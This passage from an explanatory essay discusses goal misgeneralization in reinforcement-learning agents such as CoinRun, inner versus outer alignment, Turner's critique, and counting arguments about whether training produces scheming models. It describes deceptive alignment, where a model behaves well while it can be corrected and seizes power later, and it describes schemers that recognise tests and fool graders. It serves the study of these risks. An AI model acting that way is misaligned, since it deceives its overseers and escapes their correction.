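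Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for a moved coin, and larger shares increased the effect.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that rare exceptions in training may not be enough to rule out a policy with the wrong goal. Suppose that a share α of training levels penalizes the wrong goal, that scores run from 0 to 1, and that training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. In the five-cell corridor, if the coin lies to the agent's left in 1 per cent of episodes, the average score of program B, which always goes right, is at most 0.01 below the best. If ε is 0.02, training could therefore stop at B. The theorem shows only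 that this can happen, and in CoinRun exceptions at a rate of 2 per cent were evidently enough to make a large difference.

The paper proposes to fix this by letting an adversary choose the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The adversary will keep moving the coin as long as the agent ignores it. In grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, but they sometimes failed.

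### Three claims in one sentence

Some papers make stronger claims about the CoinRun result than others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that the agent learns the goal "go to the end of the level". *Institutional AI* (2026) presents such studies as the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". Langosco and colleagues themselves say only that such an agent appears to optimize a different reward, and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

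"It learned the wrong goal" can be a behavioural claim that the agent will competently run right in new levels wherever the coin is. It can also be an internal claim that the network contains an objective other than the coin and uses it to choose moves, or a historical claim that training favoured a tendency to go right over a tendency to seek coins.

The behavioural claim requires only that the agent has a fixed policy and that "it goes right" usefully summarises that policy. If the network implements many fully equivalent algorithms, they all give the same command in every new level, so we can predict that the agent will go right without choosing among them. The prediction may still be wrong, because past behaviour is limited evidence of an agent's future choices.

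Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, and they also require that the model be *capable* of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation but fail to do so. They provisionally count a model as capable if a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task well. This condition excludes agents that just break down. The table gives their examples.

| Example | Intended goal | Goal that fits the new behaviour |
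|---|---|---|
| Monster Gridworld | collect apples and avoid monsters | collect apples and shields |
| Tree Gridworld | chop trees sustainably | chop trees as fast as possible |
| Arithmetic with unknowns | ask only for missing values, then answer | ask something, then answer |
| Coloured spheres | visit the spheres in the rewarded order | follow the partner |
| InstructGPT | be helpful, truthful and harmless | be informative, even when harmful |

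In the arithmetic example, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, was given ten sample dialogues. Each contained an expression with two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" The rule "it asks at least one question before it answers" predicts this behavior well, even though it would be odd to say that Gopher wants to ask questions.

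Even a useful summary of an agent's behaviour may not identify a precise goal. In Monster Gridworld, monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learns to collect shields. In longer episodes, it kept collecting them after the monsters had gone, but less readily than an agent that always preferred shields. Its behaviour was between what the intended goal and the most extreme wrong goal would produce. Because Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, they say a system has "no unique revealed objective".

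Langosco and colleagues use a stricter definition. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first explanation fits better and the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a reward, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. The method gives the same answer for all algorithms with the same policy. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the intended reward must be.

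The historical claim is about the training process, and the record of rewards is not enough to establish it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward when a lamp is on, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button and wait ten seconds. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that wants light and one that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so they will earn the same reward. If training reliably produces one of them, that one must be easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happens when a goal depends on simpler features or offers more frequent rewards. Researchers can investigate this by training again under altered conditions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the 2 per cent of levels, without knowing which algorithm any of the networks runs.

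Only the internal claim is directly open to the argument from many algorithms.

### Right, the end or the wall

An agent that runs past the coin may be trying to move right, reach the end of the level or find a tall wall. These goals are only training-equivalent, so a new level can separate them. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right" over "move to the wall".

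The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. One training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin. "Right" better predicts where the agent will go, because the critic doesn't choose the moves. The high values the critic gives to positions beside the wall could also become important if training continues.

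A further test could separate "right" from "away from the start" by starting the agent at the right-hand end of a level and putting the coin at the left. If the agent pushed against the right-hand wall, that would be evidence for "right". If it wandered or got stuck, we would learn little, because the unfamiliar picture might have disrupted its abilities. Shah and colleagues saw something similar when they turned the view upside down for the agent in the coloured-spheres example, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

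In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, usually found that shape mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross. Some agents had one target and others had two in succession. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never been targets.

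Training had never required these agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted that an agent would choose *x* over *y* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(score(*x*) − score(*y*))</sup>).

If *x* scores one point more than *y*, and *y* one point more than *z*, the agent should prefer *x* to *y* 73 per cent of the time and *x* to *z* 88 per cent of the time. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting.

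The order of training affected the result. Agents continued to value features of their first target after training on a second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second target. Brown and Young then built a model with a few variables that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Predicting preferences in advance is an important addition to the older demonstrations, in which researchers could identify the wrong goal only after the agent had shown it. But the model's variables need not correspond to anything inside the network, and they could predict the agent's choices well even if the network didn't represent an objective.

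### When inner alignment needs an inner objective

Inner alignment was originally a claim about a model's internals. Hubinger and colleagues treat training as an optimizer that searches for weights that serve a *base objective*, such as reward for reaching a coin. A model is inner-aligned if its mesa-objective matches the base objective, whereas *outer alignment* is the match between the base objective and what the programmers want. A model is *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

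This can happen in several ways. A cleaning robot may value sweeping dusty floors, and scatter the dust again so it can keep sweeping. Another may want as little stuff as possible to exist, and clean well only because it mistakenly thinks cleaning makes dirt disappear. In the most worrying case, *deceptive alignment*, the model understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to another goal.

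Hubinger and colleagues expect more inner search when the environment is more varied. In a simplified model, *N* kinds of situation each need their own policy, and training has a budget *P* of optimization to spend. Producing a model that does an amount *x* of its own search costs *f*(*x*), so the total optimization available in each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, if *f*(*x*) is *x*<sup>2</sup>, the best value of *x* is *N*/2, as long as the budget allows it. As *N* grows, it is better to leave more of the work to the model. The Sokoban networks extend and erase partial plans, which is some evidence that training can produce a process like search.

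The account assumes that search leads to coherent goals, but Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that it isn't sufficient. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. This system has an explicit objective and uses search, but its behavior also depends on which plans the language model proposes and on the classifier's mistakes. If it searched harder, it might tell the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but it would be unlikely to start blackmailing the hospital's administrators. A system's internal objective is therefore not always a good guide to what the system will do.

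Other researchers don't require an explicit search. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "internally-represented goals" for learned models of reward and for less explicit representations that play a similar role. The paper gives a practical reason to distinguish such goals from abilities. Better predictions will help an agent that fails because it predicts the effects of its actions badly, but they may make an agent that is planning toward the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. An agent without internally-represented goals can still misgeneralize in the behavioural sense.

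A model may also satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' conditions under one mapping but not another. If a network matches program A under a simple mapping that passes the tests for new inputs and deletion, the fact that it also matches the lookup table C is no evidence that it doesn't search, just as a complete list of a calculator's answers doesn't show that it never adds. But if we find a search only under an unrestricted mapping, we have no good reason to believe the network performs one.

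Program D, which searches for the move away from the coin and then reverses it, is a harder case for the definition. If a network matches A and D under equally good mappings, its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective under the first mapping and opposes it under the second, so we cannot say whether the network is inner-aligned. But which mapping we choose makes no difference to what the network does in the corridor, or to what happens if we cut a connection or alter a state.

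A deceptively aligned model differs from D. Shah and colleagues compare an intended model with a deceptive one that behaves well because it knows that its operators may otherwise shut it down. The two are training-equivalent, but they would act differently in some other situations, such as when the deceptive model is confident that nobody can stop it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition "goal-environment ambiguity" and shows that training under it may lead to goal misgeneralization. Researchers may find it very hard to safely create a situation that reveals the difference, but there is a fact about what each model would do in it.

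### Turner's case against the division

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner argues that nobody should aim for inner alignment. He objects to the plan of writing an objective that captures what people want and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. He would rather have an AI care about diamonds than about how highly a grader rates its plans for making them, because caring about the ratings gives it a reason to look for plans that fool the grader.

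He compares the reward used in training to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. The reward likewise doesn't have to describe the goal we want. Dog trainers who want a dog to stand on its hind legs give it a treat when it first lifts its front paws. Each reward changes the network a little, and the resulting set of tendencies is what matters. This fits CoinRun well. The rewards for reaching the coin strengthened whatever computations had moved the agent to the right, and rewards in a few levels with a moved coin strengthened different ones.

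Turner's other main argument uses people as an example. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't maximizing the activity of his brain's reward circuits, and most people wouldn't want to spend their lives stimulating those circuits. On Turner's view, human values are inner alignment failures, so ruling out such failures also rules out the only process known to have produced human values. He expects AIs, like people, to have many values, each active in some contexts.

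Several replies appear in the essay. Paul Christiano, whose description of the two-step plan Turner criticizes, says that the reward doesn't have to capture exactly what people want, as long as it tracks it closely enough in the situations the agent can reach. Rohin Shah compares the view that training optimizes a network to get high reward to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. Turner accepts that the simpler view works for chess, where we can reward wins without worrying about what each reward teaches. Hubinger partly agrees with Turner. He has called it "our biggest mistake" that the terminology presumes we would build an aligned model by finding an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes for it. By his later definition, training that rewards an agent for getting gold coins should produce an agent that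 cares about gold coins, even if someone could fool the mechanism that gives the rewards.

Turner's picture requires a less determinate goal than the original account does. It is enough to know which considerations influence a network's choices and when, without finding a single objective that it maximizes. The maze network, for example, has separate tendencies to move toward the cheese and toward the corner. Turner's argument from human values is a weaker guide to AI, because the human case shows only that good values can arise without inner alignment, not how often this would happen in a neural network.

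### Counting the goals that fit training

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that if training can't distinguish between many objectives, most mesa-optimizers that do well in it will be pseudo-aligned, because there are many more wrong objectives than right ones. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) develops a similar argument about schemers, which are models that perform well in training as a way to get power later. Many different long-term goals could give a model a reason to do this, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On a strict version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because possible schemers outnumber the other models that earn high reward. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, on which we should take the possibility seriously because there are many ways to end up with a schemer, even though nobody can count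 them properly.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 99,999,008 other sums, and a function that fits the examples could give any of 19,999 answers to each of them. Almost all these functions are useless, but the network learned to add. Similarly, only one of the 65,536 functions that fit the corridor's four training inputs always heads for the coin, but that doesn't mean a trained network has one chance in 65,536 of learning it.

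*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that such arguments err by treating every possibility as equally likely. Replies posted under it defend a version that gives simpler possibilities more weight. Suppose programs are 20 bits long. If a rule takes up 5 bits, the other 15 can have any values, so 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, programs follow that rule. Only 32 programs follow a rule that takes up 15 bits. Counting programs instead of rules therefore gives simple rules more weight, and addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. This version predicts that networks will generalize, so the comparison with addition doesn't refute it.

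But then the conclusion depends mostly on the weights, as another participant objected. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, although infinitely many other values are possible. The same participant cited CoinRun, where a huge number of strange policies would fit the few levels with a moved coin, yet training still found one that seeks coins. A defender of the counting argument answered that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, whereas a capable schemer could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. That seems right, so CoinRun provides little evidence about scheming. The original experiment also suggests that training favours easily learned goals, which are not always the ones we want.

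Belrose and Pope consider whether a rule from the philosopher Michael Huemer could save the argument. The rule allows us to treat possibilities as equally likely only at the level that explains the rest. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour, we could perhaps treat its possible goals as equally likely. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are explanatorily basic "goal realism", and reject it. They think an AI learns many habits for different contexts, and that people attribute a goal to it when doing so summarizes those habits well. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback for readers who still accept some reasoning from equal likelihood.

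Rejecting goal realism doesn't make scheming impossible. Even without a goal slot, a model could behave well while people can correct it, then take power when they can't. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The failure of a counting argument can't justify a figure that low, so their estimate has to rest on their further claims about what training favours. They argue, for instance, that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

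Counting goals also requires a rule for telling them apart. If the possible goals in the corridor are "the coin" and "something else", treating them as equally likely gives the coin a probability of one half. If we divide "something else" into the right-hand end, the wall and anything yellow, the coin's probability falls to a quarter, although nothing about the network has changed. Counting reward functions doesn't help, because potential shaping gives infinitely many with the same optimal moves. A and D are different algorithms with the same policy, so whether they count as one possibility or two depends on whether we count policies or algorithms.

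Even a clear rule for telling possibilities apart doesn't determine their probabilities. Bertrand's paradox, which Belrose and Pope mention in a footnote, illustrates this with random chords, or straight lines between two points on a circle. The probability that a chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's ends at random, but 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random, so it depends on how we draw the chord. For networks, the corresponding process is training, which starts from random weights and changes them in ways that make some results far more likely than others.

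For simple agents, we can count behaviors instead of goals. For example, we could train the same network a thousand times from different starting weights and count how many of the resulting agents follow a coin when it is moved. We would need a rule for classifying their behavior, but we wouldn't have to determine their goals. The same method would work for schemers only if we could put each model in a situation where it would reveal its scheming, and a capable schemer would try to recognize such tests.
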